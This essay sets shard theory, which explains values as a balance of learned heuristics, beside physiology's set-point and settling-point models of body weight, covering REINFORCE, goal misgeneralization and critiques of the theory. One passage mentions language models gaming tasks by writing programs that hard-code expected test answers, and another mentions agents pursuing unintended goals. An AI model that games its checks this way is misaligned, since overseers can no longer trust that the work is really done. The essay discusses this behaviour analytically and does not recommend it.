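# Shard theory and settling points: values as a balance among learned heuristics

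## What do "value", "set point" and "settling point" mean here?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an account of how reinforcement produces values in people and in artificial neural networks. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. An agent with values of this kind could pursue things quite consistently without storing one overall objective.

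Physiologists have long debated a similar possibility for body weight. Some think the brain holds a target level of fatness, called a set point, and corrects departures from it. Others think weight stays steady at a settling point, where opposing influences happen to balance. Müller, Geisler and colleagues reported in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) that the field had reached no consensus.

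### The thermostat and the lake

A set point is a target value held in a control system, such as the 20 °C set on a thermostat. The internal signal that carries this value, whether a dial position or a few bits of memory, is the reference signal. The thermostat compares the reference signal with the room temperature measured by a sensor. The difference between them is the error signal, which drives the correction. If the room is at 17 °C, the error is three degrees and the heater runs.

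*Glycemia Regulation*, a paper on blood sugar, describes the general arrangement as a loop between a controller and a controlled system, whose output feeds back to damp its own fluctuations. Thermostats and cruise controls are the usual teaching analogies for such loops in the body. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* mentions both, but argues that blood calcium and blood glucose have no set points.

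The lake example comes from Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*. Rain falling in the hills feeds the lake, and water flows out faster as the lake gets deeper. Suppose 10 units of water arrive each day and the outlet releases 2 units a day for every metre of depth. At 6 metres, 12 units leave and the lake falls. At 4 metres, only 8 leave and it rises. It settles at 5 metres. This is its settling point, a steady level at which opposing influences balance, with no stored target. The outflow supplies the restoring force, which pushes the system back towards its steady level and grows as the system moves away from it. If the rain increases to 12 units a day, the lake settles at 6 metres. Speakman and colleagues add the condition that one flow must be independent of the level and the other must vary with it.

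People confuse set points and settling points because the same equation can describe both. At depth h, the lake gains 10 − 2h units a day, which equals 2 × (5 − h). The second form could also describe a system that measures its distance from a set point of 5 metres and corrects the difference. In the lake, however, 5 is only the rainfall divided by the outlet's rate, and nothing stores that number or compares the depth with it. *The equations of ametropia*, a paper on predicting short-sightedness, applies one equation, in which change is proportional to the gap from equilibrium, to both bodily regulation and Newton's law of cooling, which governs a cup of coffee on a table. A good fit to that equation therefore doesn't show whether a system has a set point.

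A return to the old level can't distinguish a set point from a settling point either. When rain resumes after a drought, the lake climbs back to 5 metres, as a defended level would. Speakman and colleagues describe the same mistake of inferring a set point when a dieter goes back to the former diet and regains the lost weight. A lasting change in one of the influences is a better test. If a window is left open all winter, the room still returns to 20 °C, provided the heater is strong enough, whereas a lasting change in rainfall moves the lake's level permanently.

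Even this test is weak if the set point itself can change. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* cites evidence that chronic overeating can shift the body's set point upward. Speakman and colleagues object that a set point that changes with marriage or television habits is not set. The objection is fair when behaviour is the only evidence, because a target that can change with circumstances is compatible with any steady weight. But examining the mechanism could still reveal a stored target, just as a thermostat has a setting even if someone keeps changing it.

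### How a trained network chooses

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action for what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours quick routes. The overview also notes that control theorists call the environment the plant and the agent the controller. Calling an agent a controller in this sense does not imply that it has a set point, because the term covers anything that picks actions.

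A policy network is a neural network that computes the policy. In the common design that Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the network gives each action a in situation s a score h(s, a), which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(h(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. In Santana's example, scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051.

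Those scores can themselves be sums. For example, the three actions might be "go right", "go left" and "wait", and the agent might have learned two rules. One is active when the floor ahead is clear, and it adds 2.0 to "right" and subtracts 1.0 from "left". The other is active when an enemy approaches from the left, and it adds 1.0 to "right" and 0.1 to "wait". When both are active, the totals are 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1, which are Santana's scores. If the floor is blocked, only the enemy rule is active. The scores become 1.0, 0 and 0.1, and the probability of going right drops from 0.93 to 0.56, although neither rule has changed.

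Real networks have no tidy list of rules, but they work in a partly similar way. In the standard network that Santana describes, each final score is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, plus a constant. A common type of unit in that layer outputs zero unless its input is positive, so it contributes to the scores in some situations but not in others.

Training adjusts the weights. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods, runs the agent for an episode and then changes the weights. According to the textbook account in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable. In a softmax policy, a reward pushes the chosen action's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other score down in proportion to that action's own probability. If the agent above goes right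 and the return is 1, the pushes are +0.068 for "right", −0.017 for "left" and −0.051 for "wait". If it had waited and earned the same return, the push for "wait" would have been +0.949, because the same reward changes the scores far more when the chosen action was improbable.

The push then changes the weights that produced the scores. When the scores are weighted sums of features, the weight of any feature that is zero at that moment stays the same. This is the simplest form of credit assignment, the procedure that determines which of the computations preceding a reward to strengthen, and by how much. In a human example from CHAI's notice, someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to tell a joke.

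In shard theory, a heuristic is a learned rule or computation that pushes toward certain actions when certain inputs are present, like the two rules about floors and enemies. A shard is a group of contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, adds that reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. A bid is an active shard's push for or against an action or plan. An agent's values, in this sense, are the combined pull of its shards on its decisions. "Value" has an unrelated technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it. A shard theorist who says that someone values friendship is describing what steers that person, which may not involve any forecast of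 reward.

Heuristics that worked in training can fail under distribution shift, when an agent meets situations that differ from those it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ignored it and still ran skillfully to the end of the level.

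This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent. Langosco and colleagues formalize competent pursuit by saying that an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it gets low reward but its path is more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward function than under a mixture of policies with no such structure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also requires that the system can still achieve the intended goal. Both definitions depend only on what the agent does and can do, so the CoinRun agent counts as pursuing the end of the level whether or not anything inside it represents the end of the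 level.

### Three things "the agent has goal G" can mean

A claim about what an agent values can describe the agent's behaviour, what training rewarded, or what the agent stores and consults. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) name each of these in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The behavioral objective is the one the agent appears to optimize, judging by its actions. The base objective is the criterion that training used to select among possible systems. If the trained system searches through possible outputs and picks those that score well on some objective, that objective is the mesa-objective.

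They illustrate the gaps with a maze. Training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and all the doors happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may then head for the red objects instead of the doors. We can't tell from the rewards or the behaviour what is inside the agent. It might hold a description of red things and search for routes to them, or it might have a collection of heuristics that each turn it toward patches of red.

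A represented objective is a goal that an agent stores and consults when choosing. The term is broader than Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-objective, which requires search. A thermostat has a represented objective but no mesa-objective, because it consults its set temperature without searching. The lake has neither, though a visitor could truthfully describe its behaviour as keeping to 5 metres. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything, because the designer did the optimizing earlier when choosing its shape. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

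Some cases are hard to classify. Santana trains a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for every time step until the pole tips too far or the cart strays. The policy has eight weights, four for "left" and four for "right", which multiply the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn to score each action. When the higher-scoring action was always chosen, the trained policies consistently reached the maximum of 500 steps. Training rewarded lasting longer, and the trained policies act to keep the pole upright. None of the weights specifies that the pole should be upright, but the angle is measured from the vertical, so the choice of zero on the sensor's scale supplies the target. It is unclear whether that counts as a stored set point, and in networks with millions of weights there are more places where a set point could be stored unnoticed.

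Behaviour alone is a poor guide to a system's goals, even when its goal has been stated explicitly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid. In one version, the grid also contained a useless key. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. Saying that its goal is the square describes this agent well but doesn't explain the detours. An observer who saw only the moves could attribute them to a second, weaker pull or to incompetence. Arghal and colleagues conclude that attributing goals requires examining a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and that no established method yet does so reliably.

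### The question

If an agent's values are a balance among heuristics, is that balance like the level of the lake, and what follows if it is? Neither shard theorists nor physiologists appear to have drawn this analogy between their fields, so its only support is how well its parts correspond.

The lake has a restoring force because its outflow changes with its depth. The two-rule example has no such force. The agent adds up the bids once and acts, and nothing corrects the total when it is higher or lower than usual, so the total alone is not an equilibrium. If a trained agent has a settling point, something must correct deviations from it, as the outlet does for the lake. This might happen during a long deliberation, over the course of training, or through the way the agent's actions change what it sees next.

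An agent with a set point, like the thermostat, would keep its target in new surroundings, and someone who found the right place in its network could read the target and maybe change it. In an agent with a settling point, like the lake, a change in any one influence could shift what the agent pursues, even if every heuristic stayed as training left it. Someone searching its network for the goal would find only the counterparts of the lake's rainfall and outlet, and would have to work out the goal from those.

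## How does shard theory say that training produces values?

Pope and Turner published shard theory on LessWrong in September 2022, in a post mostly about people. They wanted to explain how someone comes to care about friends, sweets or strangers' children when genes cannot specify most of these things in the brain. In their account, genes supply a learning procedure and some fairly simple rewards, and a child's values develop from these through experience.

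### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes lay out the large-scale plan of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, but the local connections start out more or less random. They also assume that the brain learns by self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts itself when a prediction turns out wrong. Over time, it builds a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what. Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. An innate reward system responds to simple events, such as sugar on the tongue, and strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to them.

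In a 2023 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope accepted that some behaviour is innate, such as the heartbeat, flinching from pain, and probably a tendency in infants to look at faces. He also gave evidence that brains and artificial networks learn in similar ways. When people and a language model process the same text, a linear formula can predict activity in the people's language areas from activity inside the model, but the prediction is much worse if the model is untrained. This suggests that brains and networks are alike in some respects after learning, but it is weaker evidence about how random the cortex is at birth.

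Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, attacked the assumption about random wiring in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" view of human nature and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it. Geneticists measure heritability as

h² = V_G / V_P,

where V_P is the variance of a trait across a population and V_G is the part of it that goes with genetic differences. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.3, the simplest method doubles the gap and puts heritability at 0.4. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 0.49. For values in particular, *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of the published twin studies, gives significant estimates from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The environment that family members share generally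 had a weaker effect.

Pope replied in the comments on *The heritability of human values* that his own rough guess was already about half, and that the theory is about how genes influence values. Someone whose reward system responds strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking ice cream more than most people do, so a taste for ice cream can be heritable even though no gene specifies ice cream. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose earlier writing seems to be the basis for the assumption, made the same point in that discussion. He likes thousands of particular things, including a certain chocolate, river and neighbour, and nobody supposes he has a gene for each.

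Miller also rejected the reasoning behind the assumption. Pope and Turner had argued that the genome can't directly wire in a fear of death, because it can't locate the neurons in which a given brain will form the concept of death. Miller answered that genes build hearts and retinas without having to locate a finished one. But the comparison doesn't remove the difficulty, because a heart develops in much the same place in everyone and a learned concept may not.

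Miller also thought the theory implied that heritability should fall as people grow up, whereas for many traits, including general intelligence, it rises. Pope thought it didn't imply this, because the reward system keeps working throughout life. Similarly, an artificial agent behaves randomly at first and reflects its reward function more and more as training goes on.

So heritability alone doesn't refute the theory, but it is harder to explain how simple rewards could produce heritable differences in religion or politics. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Pope about religion, Pope suggested that some people's reward systems might respond more strongly to awe. Byrnes considers it an open question what innate reward could incline anyone towards authoritarianism. Genes may shape such abstract values through rewards, but this hasn't been shown.

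### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to want juice. She doesn't yet know what a juice pouch is, but while waving her arms she happens to bring one to her mouth and tastes sugar. Her reward system responds, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just before. After enough of these accidents, she develops a reflex to grab and drink from a pouch when one is in front of her.

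Credit assignment can be very crude at this stage. In an overview of the theory on LessWrong, David Udell imagines a rule that strengthens whatever the brain was doing in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. Such a rule would also strengthen irrelevant twitches. But a twitch doesn't reliably lead to sugar, so later rewards seldom strengthen it again, and at most it survives as a tic.

Meanwhile the baby's world model is improving. Suppose the pouch is behind her and she knows it. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and her old reflex gets her the juice. The reward now also strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes the juice is behind her. Her heuristics have begun to respond to where she thinks the juice is, even when she can't see it.

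Planning grows out of this. Her brain has already learned to predict what her movements will do, so a heuristic such as "if this movement would bring the pouch into view, make it" needs little new machinery, and rewards strengthen it too. Similar rewards produced the grabbing, the turning and the planning, which together make up the juice-shard.

Other shards are growing at the same time, perhaps one for the company of friendly adults. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and an adult gets neither, so learning tends to remove this dithering. The brain has to arrive at one plan, and Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. The juice-shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice and may bid against the rest. They give no exact rule for combining the bids.

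The missing rule for combining bids matters because it can change which plan wins. Suppose the baby can crawl to a pouch on the floor, to her father, or to her mother, who is holding a half-empty pouch. The juice-shard bids 2, 0 and 1.5 for these plans, and the company-shard bids 0, 2 and 1.5. If bids add up, the totals are 2, 2 and 3, and she goes to her mother because two moderate bids outweigh one strong bid. If the strongest single bid wins, she goes to the pouch or to her father.

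Neuroscientists already have a model that uses the second rule. In the writer Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions bid for fleeing, mating or tracking prey. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suppress every behaviour and release only the one with the strongest bid. A reader pointed out this resemblance to Pope and Turner and took it as support for their theory.

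Another reader complained that almost none of the true claims were original, since most had appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a machine for predicting its own inputs, or in models of the mind as many agents. To this reader, the new claims seemed confused, and the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. The theory could still be true, but evidence for bidding in the lamprey, or for prediction in the cortex, supports the older theories just as well. The lamprey evidence also doesn't help support the more distinctive claim in Pope and Turner's account, that values come from a history of simple rewards and that genes can't access learned concepts directly.

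### Why the baby comes to want juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that credit assignment strengthens only computations that actually ran, and the baby's were about where the pouch was, how to reach it and what to do with it. No computation of the form "if this will set off my sugar reward, do it" helped her get the juice, so there was none to strengthen. They conclude that she doesn't end up wanting the reward signal itself, even though that signal does all the strengthening.

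Shard theory uses this to explain why few people want to wirehead, or stimulate their own reward systems directly. An adult who likes juice can foresee that she would drink less of it if she had a wire in her brain. Her juice-shard therefore weighs against getting the wire, even though the wire would produce far more of the reward signal that created the shard.

The distinction between wanting juice and wanting reward is less clear in practice, because people also care about how juice tastes. Turner has conceded that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Turner thinks people have some desires about experience or reward, but that these are usually weaker than their desires about things in the world.

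An experiment with rats, which Pope described on AXRP, is harder to explain with the juice story. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

Past reinforcement alone can't explain this. Pope, following Byrnes, thinks that rats have an innate circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt and so becomes linked to whatever represents a source of salt in the rat's world model. When the body lacks salt, another innate mechanism makes that source attractive. On this explanation, the rat learns about the sprayer, but its sudden attraction to the sprayer comes from a change in its body. A complete description of an animal's shards would then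 have to include its bodily state, which can reverse a preference without new reinforcement.

### Values as influences on decisions

Pope and Turner define values as contextual influences on decision-making, which push for and against options with a strength that depends on the situation. They distinguish values from a utility function, which assigns each outcome the same number in every situation so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number.

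The situation that activates a shard can be a state of mind. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when someone notices they are thinking rudely and pushes their thoughts in a kinder direction. Values also affect which plans occur to us. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of the fire brigade, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear. When Filan asked whether one shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope declined to answer because he saw no evidence either way.

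Under this broad definition, a craving for doughnuts counts as a value even if the person wishes it gone. Byrnes has repeatedly objected that the word should be "desires". In the interview, Pope said that the values people call their own, in the narrower, everyday sense, are mostly those that they endorse on reflection and that others encourage. For example, someone may want to stay a good person but not mind whether they stay better at one programming language than another.

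Pope gave two reasons to doubt that working backwards from all these influences to a utility function would be useful. First, to weigh contextual shards properly, a person would have to predict every situation they will ever be in, which is probably far too much computation for any brain. Second, finding a function that an agent maximizes need not reveal much about its preferences. For example, researchers can rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimizes a quantity called its energy, with exactly the same outputs, but they would learn no more about the network's preferences from the energy function than from the weights.

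Some people who work on the theory draw a less sharp contrast. Udell, writing on LessWrong, describes shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited computing power, with each shard as one term of the function. People disagree about whether those terms would eventually merge into one consistent goal.

Shards are described as bidding, but Pope and Turner caution against thinking of them as little people. They write that shards are not full subagents, because most have no world model or mental workspace of their own. Shards range from simple reflexes to computations that can use the agent's world model to plan, and Pope and Turner estimate that most are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

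Even so, the juice-shard in its later form uses the concept of juice when it influences the baby's plans, so she has at least part of a represented objective. If Pope and Turner are right, she lacks an overall objective that determines how much juice is worth when other people are around. The theory therefore allows a network to contain many small stored goals.

### Drowning children, sweets and pigeons

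Much of the post applies the theory to familiar human behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few give the price of the suit to save a child in a distant country. According to Pope and Turner, this is because people were mostly rewarded for helping others face to face, so the sight of a child in danger activates the relevant shards strongly and a charity's letter activates them weakly.

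This fits the theory, but it fits other accounts too. People may doubt that the donation will arrive, or expect someone else to give. They may also have evolved to care about whoever is nearby. A stricter test would check whether people who had different early experiences of helping are moved by correspondingly different things as adults.

In the other example, a shopper stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. This is odd if the shopper maximizes a fixed utility function over sweets, health and leisure, because such a shopper could walk down the aisle and buy the right amount. It makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. While the shopper is still at the door, shards that favour health can steer them towards a route that keeps the sweets out of sight. Pope gave AXRP the same explanation for why people hide Oreos from themselves. A utility function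 could accommodate the detour if it gave negative value to the effort of resisting temptation, but one would have to add that term specially, whereas in shard theory the detour follows from the way shards work.

Udell's overview on LessWrong extends the idea from a single temptation to a change of character. In its example, a student turns down the best law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse. She makes this choice while her other shards still outweigh the egotistic one.

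Filan, a vegan, objected that he passes over the meat on a menu on principle, even though he doesn't think meat tastes bad. Pope replied that different shards are active when people think abstractly and when they have food in front of them, and that people whose principles determine what they order are unusual. He guessed that a learned liking for consistency in one's beliefs might help explain such people.

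ErisApprentice made a fuller version of this objection in a June 2024 LessWrong review that compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, in which animals come to associate a stimulus or an action with reward. But ErisApprentice argues that the theory leaves out top-down influence, the effect of deliberate goals on attention and choice. Neuroscientists distinguish a brain network that picks out striking things, such as the smell of smoke, from another that lets a student keep listening to a lecture because she has decided to. Conscious thought can connect experiences from quite different settings, which would make values less tied to the contexts in which they began.

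The criticism is only partly fair. The shopper's detour is itself a top-down influence, and Pope allows thoughts to activate shards. But the review also points out that people get most of their long-term aims from what others tell or show them, without having been rewarded for the thing itself. For example, a girl may want to be a doctor years before she has treated anyone. Shard theorists can say that approval rewarded her for talking about it, or that her world model supplied the idea and older shards adopted it. Both additions are plausible, but the juice example includes neither, and they would need their own evidence.

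Pope and Turner concede that one experiment counts against their account. It found that pigeons, like people, show the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with a losing course because of what one has already put into it. If a bias appears in an animal with such a different brain and upbringing, it looks less like something people learn from human experience. The result isn't decisive, though, because pigeons also learn from reward, and a pigeon that often got food by persisting might learn to persist too long.

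### Reward in artificial agents

The argument about juice and reward began as an argument about machines. In July 2022, some weeks before the main post, Turner published an essay whose thesis was that reward is not the optimization target of the agents that it trains. It starts from what reward does in an algorithm such as REINFORCE, which changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇_θ log π(a | s),

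where α is a small step size, R is the return and the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. R only scales the step or, if negative, reverses it. The formula does not put R into the network as something to seek, and the network may have no input that tells it what R was.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active in the network at the time, presumably those for recognizing and handling trash. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is, and nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that.

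Turner rejects the objection that training, because it selects agents for high reward, should eventually select one that seeks reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Hubinger and colleagues' maze with the red doors is one example. Evolution is another, since it selected for reproductive success but people mostly pursue other things. An agent selected for reward therefore won't necessarily seek it, but the argument doesn't establish which of the accompanying aims the agent will acquire, and reward could still be among them.

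Another apparent objection to Turner comes from theorems that certain reinforcement learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest return, but these theorems hold only under strong conditions, such as trying every action in every situation again and again. A robot could not explore the real world that thoroughly without soon destroying itself.

The essay is explicitly about algorithms like REINFORCE, which train a policy directly without making it search through predicted futures. Turner expected much the same to hold for agents that plan, but with less confidence. People plan, and so does the baby by the end of the juice example, so the argument about the robot doesn't automatically apply to her. For people, the argument has to depend on the order in which a child learns things, since she learns about juice long before she has any notion of a reward system.

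Language models learn in a different order. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI systems that seek reward, and then apply reinforcement learning. So by 2025 Turner had withdrawn the argument that a network early in reinforcement learning has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't make the reward signal a model's main aim. Language models often cheat at tasks, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests, but Turner counts this as finding an unintended way to do the task, not as pursuing reward for its own sake. The two can be hard to tell apart because a model with either motive may write the same program.

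### What would count against the theory?

When a reader of the original post asked what could prove shard theory false, its proponents answered that the best approach was to test its assumptions. The theory would fail if the brain did no reinforcement learning, and it would explain little if evolution had built most of the mind as specialized modules. Testing the theory as a whole is harder, because a person's shards depend on the details of their past rewards, and different pasts could produce a great variety of values. Pope added on AXRP that some people are evil, so a correct theory of human values can't rule evil out.

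"Shard" might therefore seem to be only a new word for something everyone in machine learning accepts, that networks learn to do different things in different contexts. Turner has insisted that the theory does constrain what we should expect, and that people can't explain just any behaviour by attributing it to a shard. A shard requires a history of similar reinforcement events. That history is mostly lost for an adult human, which makes it easy to invent, but developers can keep a complete record of it for an artificial agent.

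Artificial agents therefore offer the better test, and there the theory goes beyond the truism. Udell's overview on LessWrong contrasts it with two rival views, that training leaves an agent with one random stand-in for the intended goal, and that agents always seek reward itself. If shard theory is right, an agent in a varied environment should acquire many stand-ins, roughly every one that it can represent and that helped it earn reward. Pope cites a maze-solving agent that seems to have at least two. Udell wanted researchers to predict an agent's specific values from its rewards before training it, though he thought the theory would probably not succeed.

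Udell also pointed out that the theory doesn't explain why many of us get better with age at recognizing our past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. The crude credit assignment that taught the baby to grab her juice can't draw on such insights. He suggested that older shards might learn to influence which thoughts the brain rehearses, but he called the matter underexplained and said such puzzles might falsify the theory.

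Shard theory also lacks a definition of a shard that is precise enough for an experimenter to apply. Another reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, how often they fire together, and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another during training. The original post has no mathematics that would answer these questions, so two researchers could agree on every weight in a network and still disagree about how many shards it has.

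## How can a body hold steady without a target value?

In 1977, David Wirtshafter and John Davis published a thought experiment that gave physiologists a fairly exact account of how body weight can hold steady without a target value, or set point. They concluded that nothing then known about the weight of rats and people required one. They left out most of the equations, which Geary (2018) supplied in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*.

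### One weight in three systems

In Wirtshafter and Davis's system, food drives eating with a constant strength s, which depends on things like how good it tastes. A feedback signal proportional to body weight x opposes this drive, and h is the strength of the feedback. If we set a constant for the system's overall speed to 1, weight changes at the rate

dx/dt = s − hx.

Weight, x, stops changing when the monthly loss, hx, equals the monthly gain, s, so it settles at s/h. If s is 7 kg a month and h is 0.1 a month, weight settles at 70 kg. If richer food then raises s by 10%, to 7.7 kg a month, weight settles at 77 kg. After t months on the richer food, weight is x(t) = 77 − 7e^(−0.1t), so about half of the gain comes in the first seven months.

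Now add a set point r of 70 kg, and a correction proportional to the error with strength k = 0.9:

dx/dt = s − hx + k(r − x).

When s rises to 7.7, weight settles at (7.7 + 63) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 70.7 kg. It can't return to 70, because the error there would be zero and no correction would remain to oppose the extra drive. Engineers call this proportional control. Integral control removes the remaining error by also adding up past errors and correcting in proportion to their total. As long as weight stays above 70, the total keeps growing and so does the correction, so weight can only come to rest at 70. By then the accumulated correction is −0.7, which cancels the extra drive.

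Proportional control is hard to tell apart from a settling point. With s at 7.7, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = 70.7 − x. A system with no set point, a drive of 70.7 and feedback of strength 1 would obey the same equation and recover from any disturbance in the same way. If k were 0.01, the system with a set point would end up at 76.4 kg, close to the 77 kg it would reach with no set point. A tightly held weight may therefore come from strong feedback with no target, and a loosely held weight from a weak pull towards a target. *Body weight regulation models in humans*, a 2025 review by Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani in Nature Reviews Endocrinology, similarly observes that a settling-point system with a strong enough response ends up where a set-point system would.

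Wirtshafter and Davis preferred the settling point because it was simpler, and they showed that it could explain evidence that others had attributed to set points. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain involved in hunger, keep a lower weight than other rats and return to it after researchers change it. A higher h could produce this pattern as well as a lowered set point could. If h rose from 0.1 to 0.125 in the example, weight would settle at 56 and return to 56 after a disturbance. Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus become fat, but on sufficiently unappetizing food they weigh the same as healthy rats. A lower s explains this more easily than a raised set point does.

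Simplicity is a reason to try the settling point first, but it isn't evidence that the brain has no set point. Wirtshafter and Davis thought that only the discovery of a set point in the brain would justify assuming one, and forty years later Geary wrote that it still hadn't been found. But Geary also mentions some evidence for a set point. Obese patients who lose weight have great difficulty keeping it off, and some rats show something similar after a fattening diet. A changed set point seems to explain this more simply than changes in s and h.

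### Dieting and starvation

A body could return to its old weight even if nothing in it defended that weight and there were no feedback on eating. Speakman and colleagues imagine someone who weighs 70 kg and both eats and burns 12 megajoules a day. On a diet of 9 megajoules a day, this person at first burns 3 megajoules more than they eat, so they lose weight. A smaller body burns less, so the gap shrinks until the person burns only 9 megajoules a day and stops losing weight. If they go back to eating 12 megajoules, they gain weight until they burn 12 megajoules again, which happens at the old weight.

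As with the lake, one flow must be independent of the body's stores while the other varies with them. In the diet example, food intake is the independent flow, but physical activity could be instead. Speakman and colleagues find it unclear what is independent in real people, because every element of the energy balance seems to vary with body mass. This is less of a problem for Wirtshafter and Davis's system, where the amount eaten can vary with weight as long as the drive s does not.

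Geary lists Speakman and colleagues' paper among several that misunderstand settling-point control, perhaps because of this difference. Speakman and Hall (2023) later treated the two ideas as separate models and called the passive one "dynamic equilibrium." In that model, weight looks regulated only because a change in weight unavoidably changes energy expenditure.

The passive model explains the Minnesota Experiment poorly. In this study of semi-starvation, which Ancel Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers of normal weight went on a very low-calorie diet and lost a quarter of their body weight. Their weight levelled off, as the passive model predicts. But when the restriction ended, they overate and gained weight fast, whereas the model predicts that they would return to their old meals and regain weight slowly. A later analysis related the overeating to how much fat and, to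 a lesser extent, lean tissue the volunteers had lost, but found that their reaction to being restricted mattered just as much. Other studies of dieters found that resting energy expenditure falls by more than the lost weight can explain.

Speakman and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the body actively controls intake and compares itself with a target. The overeating shows that something acts on appetite, but it could happen without a target. In the equation dx/dt = s − hx, the feedback h can lower a thin person's energy expenditure or make them hungrier. If it acts on hunger, someone who has lost weight will eat more than before until the weight returns.

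*Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (Bar, Karin and colleagues, 2023) explains steady body fat with two curves. The first shows how much fat an animal ends up with at each fixed daily intake, and it rises as intake increases. The second shows how much the animal chooses to eat at each level of fat, and it falls as fat increases. The animal settles at the point where the curves cross. Bar and colleagues estimated both curves from an older experiment in which researchers tube-fed rats 40%, 100% or 160% of a normal diet for 20 days and then let them eat freely. The underfed rats overate at first and gradually ate less as their fat returned, while the overfed rats did the opposite. In the model, this happens because appetite adjusts within a day, while fat takes a week or more.

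Researchers can also use the curves to infer what has changed from how the steady state moves. Exercise and cold make a given diet support less fat, so rodents end up leaner but eat more. Drugs that block leptin, an appetite-suppressing hormone that fat tissue releases, raise both body fat and food intake, and intake overshoots before it settles. Bar and colleagues found these patterns across dozens of published rodent experiments, with a few exceptions, including three running-wheel studies in which the animals ate less before they ate more.

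Bar and colleagues call the crossing an operating point, to avoid both older terms. Their mathematics shows how little those terms can differ. When appetite responds extremely steeply to leptin, the leptin level in the model normally settles at a constant, the level that halves appetite. This constant works much like a set point for leptin, but the amount of fat still changes with diet and exercise.

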